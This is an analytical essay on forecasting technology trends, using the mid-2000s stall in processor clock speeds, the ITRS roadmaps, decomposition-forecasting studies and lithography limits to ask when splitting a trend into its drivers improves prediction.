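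The more serious mistake was about the cause, because the team's model had no term for power. The team predicted that the clock would keep rising by 12 to 19 percent a year while IPC fell. Instead, the clock stopped rising and IPC increased, so the forecast was wrong about both drivers and right only that their product would grow more slowly. Naffziger (2006) identified power as the cause in a talk that December, with a chart of processor frequency levelling off near 4 GHz under the label "Power Limits."

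Engineers disagreed at the time about whether wires limited clock speed. ITRS left wires out of its clock model because short wires shrink along with the gates they connect, and designers can give long wires their own pipeline stages, as they had already done in the Pentium 4 and the Alpha 21264. On this view, the time needed for local operations sets the clock speed. Agarwal and colleagues had already responded to a similar argument. They said it holds only if wires get shorter as gates do, and that designers kept using their extra transistors to build bigger cores.

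That reply was sound while designers kept using extra transistors to enlarge single cores. After 2004 they used the transistors to add cores instead, which kept wires short. The team had recommended something close to this, concluding that large single cores had no long-term future and that chips had to be divided into independent regions. Their advice held up better than their diagnosis, because power limits stopped conventional cores first. It is unknown whether wires would have stopped them a few years later.

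### A roadmap with the power limit missing

The 2001 roadmap is a harder case because its contributors also tracked voltage and power. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reports that 839 experts from five regions contributed. The roadmap's tables covered dozens of drivers, from the thickness of insulating layers to the number of wiring levels. The table below combines their figures with the threshold voltages and leakage currents in Kahng's 2002 slides, all for high-performance chips.

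| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.7 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 6.7 GHz | 28.8 GHz |
| Supply voltage | 1.1 V | 1.0 V | 0.7 V | 0.4 V |
| Threshold voltage | 0.19 V | 0.12 V | 0.05 V | 0.003 V |
| Leakage per unit of transistor width, 2001 = 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Maximum power | 130 W | 160 W | 190 W | 288 W |

ITRS did expect clock speed to stop doubling with each generation, because pipeline stages could not keep getting shorter. It assumed that the cycle would stay at 16 FO4 delays from the 90-nanometre generation on, so that clock speed would rise only as fast as gate speed. Its projection for 2004 was 3,990 MHz, within 5 percent of the 3.8 GHz that Intel reached. Actual clock speeds then stopped rising, while the projection kept rising by about 17 percent a year.

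They had also noticed the power problem. In the same chapter, they calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power their packages could handle by a factor of more than 20 at the end of the period. (Allan and colleagues give more than 25.) They suggested that chips might need less logic, or logic that switches less often. But nobody lowered the projected clock speed enough to bring the power within the limit.

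A rough version of that step needs only a few rows of the tables. The roadmap held chip area constant, so switching power changes in proportion to capacitance per unit area, the square of the voltage, and frequency. If the 2001 chip uses its full 130 watts and the same share of transistors switches in every cycle, then

highest clock = 1.7 GHz × power ratio / (capacitance ratio × voltage ratio²)

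Between 2001 and 2007, the smallest features shrink from 130 nanometres to 65, which doubles capacitance per unit area. Voltage falls from 1.1 volts to 0.7, so its square falls to 0.40 of the starting value. Maximum power rises by a factor of 1.46. The clock can therefore rise by a factor of 1.46 / (2 × 0.40), or about 1.8, to 3.0 GHz.

| Year | Roadmap's clock | Clock within the power limit, voltage falling as projected | Clock within the power limit, voltage stuck at 1.1 V |
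|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 1.2 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.8 GHz | 0.6 GHz |

The third column comes very close to the real clock speeds, but partly by luck. Real supply voltages stayed far above 0.4 volts. The formula also leaves out leakage, which would lower the limit, and the power that designers saved by switching off idle circuits, which would raise it. It is easy to pick the right formula once the answer is known. Still, the roadmap's numbers rule out anything near 28.8 GHz, whichever voltage is used. Its contributors had the right drivers in their tables but had not made the clock depend on the power limit.

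### Targets and predictions

In its defence, ITRS published the figures with a caveat. Its *Executive Summary* (2001) describes them as targets, meaning what would have to happen for a trend to continue, rather than predictions of what was expected to happen. Its tables mark in red the targets that no known manufacturing method could meet, which contributors called "red bricks." It would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as sure to come true, whatever its colour.

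Forecasting from the drivers means estimating voltage and leakage first, then working out the clock speed they allow, but the roadmap's contributors largely did the reverse. According to the chapter on processors, they had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistor speed, and those requirements led to transistors with heavy leakage. Kahng's slides give the goal as a 17 percent annual rise in transistor speed, labelled "historical rate." This helps explain the threshold of 0.003 volts, which is about a ninth of the thermal voltage at room temperature, so low that the transistor would hardly switch off at all. A forecaster who saw both the clock and the threshold voltage on course would not have had two independent pieces of evidence, because both rested on the same assumption.

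The defence works for single entries but is weaker for the table as a whole, since the targets for clock speed and power could not both be met without the 20-fold saving. Kahng's slides list that saving as one more requirement, a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. The roadmap was therefore consistent as a list of things to invent, but as a forecast it depended on designers achieving a 25-fold saving in fifteen years, when they had managed about eightfold over the whole period since the 386.

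The red entries could in principle have served as the warning, but they covered too many drivers at once for a reader to tell which one would fail. The foreword to the 2001 edition puts most of the red areas within five years.

### Cutting the forecast after the fact

ITRS was slow to revise its clock speed projections. Its 2005 edition came out a year after Intel had cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, yet it still projected that clock speed would rise as fast as transistor speed until 2022. The 2007 edition was the first to list maximum power among the reasons the clock could not keep its old pace. It started from 4.7 GHz and limited growth to 1.25 times per generation, or about 8 percent a year. At that rate the clock would have reached 9.4 GHz in 2016, a third of the 2001 projection but nearly twice the actual speed.

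Kahng (2013), who co-chaired the group responsible for the clock projections, describes these changes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*. In 2007 the group accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip, set by the market. Even clock growth of 8 percent a year exceeded that limit, so the group added a "magic, design-based" cut of 5 percent a year in the share of circuits that switch. The group could see that real clocks were already flattening, but it decided against projecting zero growth because it feared this would stall innovations that other kinds of chip needed.

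By then the number was clearly no longer anyone's best guess. The slower clock also let the transistor specialists lower their target from 17 percent a year to 13, which made leakage easier to control. Between 2009 and 2011 they found that even 13 percent was incompatible with the leakage requirements, and Kahng expected the clock to rise by 4 percent a year from 2013 onwards. Projected clock growth had fallen from 17 percent to 8 to 4, each time because of a constraint that engineers already knew about. *A power-constrained MPU roadmap for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* (Jeong and Kahng, 2009) describes a model that includes the power limit from the start, but it appeared eight years after the roadmap edition that needed such a model.

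### Who said that it would happen?

The roadmap was a collective document, and individual engineers may have foreseen more than it reflected. In 2013 sebnickel, a user of the online forum LessWrong, looked into this for Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The findings are in the comments under Muehlhauser's post *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013).

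The technical warnings were good, and their timing was accurate. Engineers had described three kinds of leakage long before any of them became critical: current through a switched-off transistor, through the thin insulator under the gate, and from the transistor's terminals into the silicon beneath. In 1995, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi set out guidelines for shrinking transistors until 2004 and concluded that leakage would cause relatively little trouble until then. Jan Rabaey warned in a standard textbook that power was becoming a dominant concern for CMOS, and that this time no new technology seemed ready to take over.

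sebnickel found many sources, including the roadmaps, that warned scaling might hit a wall between about 2003 and 2005, but none that predicted it would. Agarwal and colleagues came closer, stating flatly that growth in clock speed would "soon slow precipitously." But they expected clock speed to rise with gate speed, so they too foresaw a slowdown and not a stall.

The search was also incomplete. Muehlhauser paused it before sebnickel could obtain the roadmaps of 1994, 1997 and 1999, and most of the industry insiders who replied to questions discussed the physics rather than the forecasts. sebnickel was puzzled that power was not listed as a limit on the clock until 2007. The 2001 edition partly explains this. Its pages on power management, directly after the passage on clock frequency, discuss the power limit at length, so the contributors knew about the limit but did not connect it to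 clock frequency.

Robert Dennard, one of those who answered, declined to say whether the optimistic projections had been wishful thinking. He added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

### Foresight or hindsight?

Muehlhauser used the clock stall to explain two ways of forecasting. An inside view is based on the details of how something works, and an outside view on how similar things have behaved before. Here, a forecaster taking the outside view would expect processor speed to keep growing, because it had done so for decades through several changes of technology. A forecaster taking the inside view would see that energy per calculation was not falling as fast as calculations per second were rising, and would expect trouble from heat around 2005. Muehlhauser argued that an inside view works best when the causes are well understood and there are few similar cases to learn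 from, and gave the stall as an example.

A commenter objected that this sounded like hindsight. If some experts predicted the break and others denied it, a later reader can always find the ones who were right. The commenter would accept the example only if nearly all the experts who reasoned from the details had predicted the break, or if the ones who predicted it had not wrongly predicted it before.

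The first condition fails, because the roadmap's contributors reasoned from more details than anyone and still published a forecast of 28.8 GHz. The second is harder to judge, because it needs a list of earlier forecasts that failed, and nobody in the discussion had one. Agarwal's paper is easy to find partly because a slowdown followed it. A 1990 paper that derived an equally careful ceiling but turned out to be wrong would have attracted fewer readers since. The two forecasts are also not independent successes, because Agarwal and colleagues took their projections for future wires from the 1999 roadmap.

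Other commenters relied on memory, and their memories conflict. One software developer recalled that everyone in their circles expected clock speeds to stop rising at a few gigahertz, because light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock. Another remembered loose talk in the trade press of 10 or 20 GHz. The argument from light gives roughly the right limit, but it does not explain the stall. At 3.8 GHz light travels about 8 centimetres per cycle, more than four times the width of a large processor, and designers had already learned to spread long signals over several cycles. Counting forecasts like this as successes would overstate how well the inside view did.

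Detailed causal reasoning arguably succeeded in part. It showed that the old growth rate could not last, which extrapolation would not have shown, and it identified the leakage that later stopped voltage from falling. But it did not produce a public forecast that clock speeds would stop rising. Dennard's remark suggests that the lack of one may not have been entirely a failure of understanding. An engineer in 2001 who thought a stall fairly likely still had reason to plan for faster clocks, because a company that stopped trying would fall behind if its competitors found a way to keep raising speeds.

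## When does splitting a trend into parts improve a forecast?

The clock stall is a single case, and everyone who studies it knows how it ended. Forecasting researchers have tried the same method, which they call decomposition, on many other series, including road deaths, computer sales and inflation. A forecaster breaks a series into parts, forecasts each part and recombines the results.

Splitting a trend into its drivers can improve a forecast only if the forecaster treats the drivers differently, for example by extending one and capping another. From 1990 to 2002, processor clock speeds grew 33.5 percent a year, with faster gates contributing 17.3 points and shorter cycles 16.2. Extending both drivers at those rates gives exactly the same forecast as extending the clock speed itself. The same is true for any number of drivers if the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of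 each one over the same years. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, prove a more general version: if least-squares regressions forecast the parts and the total from the same predictors, the forecasts of the parts always add up to the forecast of the total.

### Series with opposing causes

Road deaths show why forecasting the parts of a trend separately might help. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) express the number of deaths on UK roads as traffic volume multiplied by deaths per unit of traffic. Traffic grew because people drove more, and the death rate fell because safety improved. Each part has a steady direction, but the trend in total deaths depends on which was stronger at the time, so it is a poor guide to the future. For a ten-year forecast from 1967, multiplying separate forecasts of the two parts was more accurate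 than extending the death series.

They repeated the exercise from many starting years and added series on injuries and accidents. Before each forecast, they tested whether the parts were as easy to forecast as the total. Splitting reduced the error by 16 percent in the 150 forecasts where the test favoured it, but increased the error by 42 percent in the 75 where the test did not. Splitting every time would have gained roughly nothing, so the benefit came from using the test to decide when to split.

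Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, gave two conditions under which splitting a trend should improve a forecast. The forecaster must know enough about the subject to find parts that known causes push in a consistent direction, and must be able to forecast each part fairly accurately. They tested the conditions on 12 annual series, between 16 and 56 years long, covering car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. They made 800 forecasts for one to ten years ahead by moving the starting year forward one step at a time. Splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half for the nine series that met the conditions wholly or partly, but made little difference for the other three.

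That is a large effect, but the 800 forecasts overlap heavily and come from only 12 series in five subject areas. Counting series that met the conditions "partially" also leaves room for judgement. The median error is an unhelpful measure for breaks, because a method could halve it and still miss the year in which the trend changes.

*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites a review, also co-written by Armstrong, of 16 earlier studies, all of which found that decomposition improved accuracy. In the eight studies that measured the gain, errors fell by 35 percent on average. These uniformly positive results are hard to reconcile with the 75 forecasts that decomposition made much worse, unless researchers mostly studied series that suited the method.

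Tessier and Armstrong's own test, on sales by American hotels and motels, split each forecast into an estimate of current sales and a forecast of the change from there. Better estimates of current sales cut the average error by 29 percent with one model of change and 45 percent with another. With the first model, though, the gain faded in longer-range forecasts. The error one year ahead fell from 15.9 to 7.2 percent, but the error four years ahead was 14.4 percent either way.

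### Do processors meet the conditions?

Processor performance only partly meets the conditions under which splitting a trend improves a forecast. Known causes pushed transistor density and gate speed steadily upwards, and both kept rising after 2004. The trends in supply voltage and clock frequency broke because those drivers were under conflicting pressures. Leakage worked against lower voltages, and the power limit worked against faster clocks.

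Forecasters could predict the parts fairly accurately a few years ahead but not over a decade. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected clock speed to within 5 percent for 2004, but its projection for 2016 was about six times too high. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum suggest checking each part by forecasting years already in the record. The roadmap's clock projection would have passed such a check in 2004, just before it failed, because the check measures how steady a trend has been rather than how close it is to a limit.

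The journal abstract of *Decomposition by causal forces* lists stricter conditions. Uncertainty must be high, the parts must be easier to forecast than the total, and the causes must push the parts in different directions. Processor performance in the 1990s did not meet the last condition, because clock frequency and work per cycle were both rising. Power density did meet it, because rising clock frequency raised it and falling voltage lowered it, much as traffic and safety had opposite effects on road deaths. On this evidence, a forecaster in 2001 would have gained more from splitting power density than from splitting performance.

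### The case for forecasting the total directly

A forecast built from many drivers is more complicated than one line through a performance chart, and complicated forecasts have a poor record. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave numerical results, complexity raised errors by 27 percent on average, according to their summary in Wharton Magazine.

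Armstrong recommends both decomposition and simplicity, and the two are compatible. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can easily understand it, including how its parts relate to each other. Traffic multiplied by death rate is simple by this definition, but a table of dozens of chip drivers, in which voltage affects gate speed, leakage and power at once, probably isn't. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2014) argues that no simple rule works automatically, without a look at the data. It was responding to another of Armstrong's rules, that forecasters should be conservative, but the objection applies here too.

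Economists have long argued about whether to model a total directly or through its parts, usually for quantities such as inflation, which is a weighted average of price changes. In 1960, Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches asked whether aggregation is necessarily bad. In two cases they examined, equations for the total explained more than equations for the units that made it up, as Zellner (2009) recounts in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*. This was surprising because data on the parts contain everything in the total and more. Robert Solow called the belief in disaggregation one of the "deep-seated prejudices" of economists.

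One explanation is that the units respond to common influences. If demand rises for a whole industry, every firm's sales rise with it, while each firm's quirks tend to average out. *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data* (Welsch and Kuh, 1974) shows that estimates from totals become more precise when the units' explanatory variables move together. However, the paper mainly compares totals with a small sample of units, so someone with nearly all the detailed data has little reason to discard it.

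In theory, whether splitting a trend helps depends on what the forecaster knows. *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2006) shows that with full knowledge of how the parts behave, forecasting each part and adding up the results is as good as any other method. Predicting the total directly from past data on the parts is equally good and avoids forecasting each part. In practice, forecasters have to estimate how the parts behave from limited data, and each additional relationship they estimate adds error.

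Hendry and Hubrich tested whether splitting euro area inflation into parts improves forecasts of the total, using prices for unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. One month ahead, the best forecast came from a model of total inflation that also used selected data on the parts. Twelve months ahead, no other model beat a simple one that used only past total inflation. They point to shocks that moved several prices in the same direction as a reason why adding up forecasts of the parts did not do better, since the errors did not cancel.

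Later evidence is also mixed. Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol (2020), in *Weigh(t)ing the basket*, compared forecasts made from 56 successive sets of euro area data between 2005 and 2019. For single-figure forecasts, predicting total inflation directly was about as accurate as adding up forecasts of its components. For forecasts that gave a probability for each possible outcome, the direct method was usually better, although several earlier studies they review found the opposite. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) found that the ranking of methods also depends on the level of detail. It scored 19 methods on sales to a marketplace's buyers, first as one total and then in up to 625 groups. The method the company already used ranked near the top for the total and fell towards the bottom as the groups got smaller.

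A compromise is to keep one model of the total and feed it data on the parts. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, found that this improved forecasts in simulations and for American inflation. For processors, it would mean predicting performance from past performance, voltage, power and other drivers. But such a model learns from past relationships. A model fitted to data from the 1980s, when voltage stayed flat and performance climbed, would have treated flat voltage as harmless. Predicting that it would become harmful required knowledge of the physics of leakage, which the model could not have learned from 1980s performance data.

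### When errors cancel and when they add

When a forecast is made by multiplying its parts together, the errors in the parts multiply too. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy give the example of two parts whose forecasts are each 20 percent too high, which makes the forecast of the total 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one forecast is too high by a factor of 1.2 and the other is too low by the same factor, the errors cancel.

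Most cases fall in between. On a logarithmic scale, the errors of two drivers add, and the variance of the total error is

s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical sizes of the two errors and ρ is their correlation, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). The table gives the typical error in a total when the forecast of each driver is typically off by a factor of 1.2.

| Errors in the drivers | Two drivers | Eight drivers |
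|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| All in the same direction | 1.44 | 4.30 |

Results from forecasting inflation and economic growth do not apply directly to a product of drivers. When eight prices are averaged with equal weights, unrelated errors of 20 percent in each price produce an error of only about 7 percent in the average. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of averaging to estimate current economic growth in the euro area from data on its 19 member countries. It divides the error into parts due to imprecise estimates, wrongly treating different countries alike, and unpredictable shocks. If shocks in different countries are independent, their contribution to the variance of the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of countries.

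They also prove that a single equation fitted to all the countries together beats one fitted to the euro area total, because it uses far more data. Computing doesn't offer this advantage, because the same equation might describe growth in both France and Portugal, but not both voltage and the number of cores. Each driver needs its own model, fitted to its own short history.

Errors in opposite directions do occur in chip forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues' errors about clock speed and instructions per cycle partly offset each other in their forecast of performance. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous, and they are likely when several forecasts share an assumption, as the roadmap's clock and transistor targets did. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended Grunfeld and Griliches's test for choosing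 between totals and parts to allow for correlated errors. Using the test therefore requires knowing how the errors are correlated as well as how large they are.

### How long it takes to notice a break

All these studies measure accuracy over ordinary years. Someone watching for breaks has the narrower problem of detecting a break that has already begun or predicting one that has not. Detection needs only data, and a short calculation gives the time it takes.

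Suppose the logarithm of a series has followed a straight line whose slope is known, with random noise of standard deviation σ around it each year. The slope then changes by Δ. After n years, the forecaster fits a new line to the points since the break. For n evenly spaced points, the squared distances from the middle year add up to about n³/12, so the standard error of the new slope is about √(12σ²/n³). The change stands out at the usual 5 percent level once it is about twice that size:

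Δ = 2 × √(12σ²/n³), which gives n ≈ (48σ²/Δ²)^(1/3)

The wait before a break can be detected depends only on the ratio of the noise, σ, to the change, Δ. Doubling the noise or halving the change makes the wait about 1.6 times as long. A break can therefore be detected earlier in a driver than in the total only if it is larger relative to the noise in the driver than to the noise in the total.

Both outcomes are possible. The numbers below are hypothetical, though a Δ of 0.17 is close to what faster gates contributed to clock growth in the 1990s.

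| Illustrative case | Series | σ | Δ | Years to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver clearer | Driver | 0.15 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| | Total | 0.25 | 0.085 | 7.5 |
| Total clearer | Driver | 0.40 | 0.17 | 6.4 |
| | Total | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.6 |

In the case that favours tracking the driver, other drivers speed up and offset half of the loss, so the break in the total is smaller and harder to see. In the case that favours tracking the total, the driver is noisy, but its noise cancels out noise in other drivers. This can easily happen when analysts calculate one driver from another. If they calculate instructions per cycle by dividing performance by clock frequency, every error in the clock figure produces an opposite error in instructions per cycle, and neither affects the total.

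The formula is optimistic. It assumes that the forecaster knows when the break began, and even then the chance of having noticed it after n years is only about one half. It also assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last, which is often false for technology because a good design also raises performance in every later year. If every shock is permanent and σ is the size of the yearly shock, the wait becomes 4σ²/Δ². It would then take 35 years to detect the break in the total in the first case, and 22 years to detect it in the driver in the second.

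Supply voltage left its trend about three years before the benchmarks slowed. Even a forecaster who needed only 3.3 years to be sure of the voltage break would have confirmed it at about the time performance growth was already falling. That would have been too late to predict the slowdown, but still much better than waiting for the benchmarks to confirm it.

### The cost of watching many series

Each additional driver is another chance of a false alarm. If eight independent drivers are all still on trend, and the forecaster tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

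1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

So a single round of testing has a 34 percent chance of indicating a break that has not happened. Repeating the tests every year raises the risk. The risk would be lower if the drivers tended to move together, because the tests would then be partly redundant.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each series. Testing each of the eight at about 0.6 percent returns the overall risk to 5 percent. The slope change must then reach about 2.7 standard errors, which lengthens the wait by roughly a quarter. Detecting the break that took 3.3 years would now take just over 4, so tracking that driver separately would have less of an advantage.

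An alarm's reliability also depends on how common breaks are. Suppose that one driver in ten has broken, and that the test catches half of these breaks but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other drivers. Out of 1,000 drivers, it would flag 50 real breaks and 45 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be wrong. A forecaster can improve on this by checking whether the apparent break has a physical cause. Voltage stayed flat in the 1980s because of the need for compatibility, not for a physical reason.

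### What prediction needs beyond past data

If two drivers have identical records up to today but one will stall next year, no statistical method can tell them apart from those records, however finely someone splits the records. Hendry and Hubrich's 2011 paper reports a related result for shifts in the underlying relationships that occur just as a forecast is made. Such shifts make all the methods compared in the paper less accurate but don't change which is more accurate, so using data on the parts offers no special protection against them.

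Knowing what drives a trend can improve a forecast. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) classifies the influences on a trend by the direction in which they push it, and uses the classification to weight each extrapolation. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy describe a test on 104 annual series in which this method reduced the median error by more than 4 percent one year ahead and by 12 percent six years ahead. These gains are modest, but they require very little knowledge, since an expert can usually classify a series in less than a minute.

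The benefit is clearer when the known causes push against the recent trend. Armstrong and Collopy (2001) examined 671 forecasts that extended such trends. In 81 percent of them, the actual outcome differed from the forecast in the direction the causes were pushing, and for forecasts six years ahead the figure was 89 percent. Voltage was a trend of this type in 2001, because the roadmap projected further declines while leakage worked against them. A forecaster who applied this finding would have correctly expected the roadmap's voltages to be too low.

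Direction alone does not give a date. For that, a forecaster needs either a limit on the driver itself or a constraint that ties it to other quantities. With a limit, the time left follows from the calculation used for pipelining, which gave between zero and six years in 2001. An error in the limit shifts the date by

error in years = ln(factor by which the limit is wrong) / growth rate

If the estimated limit is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted end date moves by 14 years for a driver growing at 5 percent a year, by 4.3 years for pipelining, at about 16 percent a year, and by one year for a driver that doubles every year. A rough limit is therefore enough to date the end of a fast trend but is of little use for a slow one. The calculation also assumes that growth continues at full speed up to the limit, but engineers often slow down earlier because each further step costs more.

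A constraint works the same way but applies to a combination of drivers. If voltage stops falling and the other drivers keep their usual pace, so that power doubles every two years, a 100-watt design reaches the 130-watt limit of air cooling in about nine months. If buyers accepted 260 watts, the limit would come two years later. The forecast that the old pattern must end soon is robust, and it can be made before performance slows.

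Under the power constraint, clock speed, transistor density and chip area cannot all keep growing as before while voltage stays fixed. The constraint does not determine which of them will slow, because that depends on what designers and buyers are most willing to give up.

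## Why can the total keep growing when one driver fails?

When one driver stalls, the money and engineers that went into it can move to others, as they moved from faster clocks to more cores after 2004. This substitution is the best reason to trust the trend in the total over the trends in its separate drivers. A forecaster who correctly predicted that clock speeds would stall could still have been wrong about computing as a whole, by assuming that every other driver would continue at its old pace.

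The power limit that stopped clock speeds from rising also made adding cores more attractive. By the cube rule for power and frequency, a core at 79 percent of full speed uses about half the power, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. Two such cores use no more power than one full-speed core but do about 1.6 times the work, if the work divides evenly between them.

To replace the clock's contribution completely, cores had to multiply at the clock's old continuous rate of 33.5 percent a year, so

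years for the number of busy cores to double = ln 2 / 0.335 = 2.1

Transistor counts were doubling at about that pace, so chipmakers had enough transistors to do it. Some substitution did happen on the desktop, but it was far from complete. At 2.1 years per doubling, a desktop chip with one core in 2004 would have had more than 200 by 2020, but Nintil gives 10 for Intel's latest and 64 for AMD's largest.

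### Which total?

Nintil compares a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with Intel's i9-9900KS, a chip about fifteen years younger, on a benchmark called Geekbench.

| Measure | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.6× | 3% |
| One core | 9.2× | 16% |
| All cores together | 44× | 29% |
| *Earlier trend, if it had continued* | *about 440×* | *50%* |

Single-thread performance plainly had a break. Throughput kept rising, but on this benchmark it also fell short of the old trend, by a factor of about ten. (The 50 percent comes from a different benchmark, so that factor is rough.)

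The break appears later when the total covers more kinds of computing. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, counted new types of chip and rented cloud computing as well as ordinary processors. They found that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace through the mid-2000s and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Someone waiting for a single program to finish would have noticed when clock speeds stopped rising, but a company renting computers by the hour might not have.

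The speed of the fastest supercomputers rose by twelve orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2015, doubling every 1.3 years, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. That series ignores price, so a government can also push it up by buying twice as many chips.

This choice of totals weakens the case for the aggregate curve. After almost any break, someone can find a broader total that kept growing, so a forecast means little unless the forecaster names the total beforehand.

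### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known case for forecasting from the aggregate trend. Its chart of calculations per second per $1,000 starts in 1900 and covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Each technology eventually ran into limits, and Kurzweil argued that an approaching limit creates pressure to develop a successor. For example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors, which already had a small market in radios. On this view, forecasters who study the limits of the current technology will repeatedly and wrongly predict the end of growth.

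According to the figures in Communications of the ACM, the chart rises by 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000, which is about 46 doublings, or one every 2.2 years. (The magazine's caption gives 1.3 years, which does not follow from its own numbers.) The line looks smooth partly because of the chart's scale. A ten-year halt in progress would have lowered all the later points by only a tenth of the chart's height.

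The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, built a separate series that is much less smooth. Computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2 percent a year, and then by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Extending the prewar trend from 1940 would have given roughly a fourfold gain by 2001, but the actual gain was about 400 billion-fold. A change of technology can therefore change the growth rate, and this one brought the largest break in the record, an upward one.

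Growth varied after the war too. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's figures show a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or 78 percent a year. The total gain since manual calculation is also uncertain. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts it at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. At 55 percent a year, growing from the lower figure to the higher one would take nearly nine years.

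Five technologies also give only four transitions, a small sample. If each transition had an even chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. And people draw such charts in a field where the transitions succeeded.

Kurzweil's forecast for the years since 2001 was partly right. Coyle and Hampton found that computation kept getting cheaper at the old pace for more than a decade. But Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to replace flat chips, and the gains came instead from silicon transistors working in parallel.

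Kurzweil's explanation of the growth rate also depended on the driver that failed. In the Edge talk *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that computing power was doubling every 12 months because every two years chipmakers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the transistors ran twice as fast. Once clock speeds stalled, that reasoning supported a doubling only every 24 months, which over ten years means 32-fold growth instead of 1,024-fold. To keep up the faster pace, chipmakers would have needed a third source of growth that Kurzweil's argument did not include.

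### Limits that engineers passed

Two studies of single components support the case for the aggregate better than the century-long chart does, because they compare the limits experts announced with what happened later.

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Rebecca Henderson (1994) studied optical lithography, the process that prints a chip's pattern. Light shines through a patterned plate, called a mask, and a lens projects the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. She collected costs and sales for every commercial development project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. From 1977 on, industry experts confidently forecast that light would soon give way to X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths.

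Their forecast came from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k is a constant that depends on the resist and on how well the factory controls the process. Experts took k to be 1 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 240 nanometres. (Henderson calls this the "i-line", whose wavelength is really 365 nanometres, but the calculation uses 240.)

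A larger lens would print finer lines, but it would also reduce the depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer's surface can be out of position before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Chipmakers around 1980 wanted a depth of focus three times the smallest feature. With k at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 / NA. Setting that ratio to 3 limits NA to 0.167, which makes the smallest feature 240 nm / 0.167, or about 1.4 micrometres.

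| Assumption | NA | k | Smallest feature at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts around 1980 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 micrometres |
| Depth of focus need only equal the feature size | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 micrometres |
| Better resists and process control, in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 micrometres |
| The same, under research conditions | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometres |

By 1994 production machines were printing lines well under a micrometre wide, and experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres. In the table, the limit falls sixfold with no change in wavelength, the one quantity the experts had treated as decisive. Larger lenses account for a factor of three, and a smaller k for the remaining factor of two.

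Henderson traces the mistake to assumptions that the industry had stopped questioning. The leading machines of the late 1970s focused light with mirrors, and raising the numerical aperture of a mirror system above 0.167 was very hard. Machines with glass lenses did not have that problem, and Nikon and Canon, which entered the industry in the early 1980s, made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chipmakers also learned to work with a shallower focus. The calculation had treated their old focus requirement, which was a habit, as a physical limit.

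Experts kept making the same forecast. According to SemiWiki, the backers of X-ray lithography assumed that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres, but manufacturers later used light for the 14-nanometre generation. The names of recent generations no longer match the size of any feature, so this comparison overstates the improvement. Griff Resor describes another roadmap that put the limit for light at 0.10 micrometres, and says that the roadmap "didn't last long."

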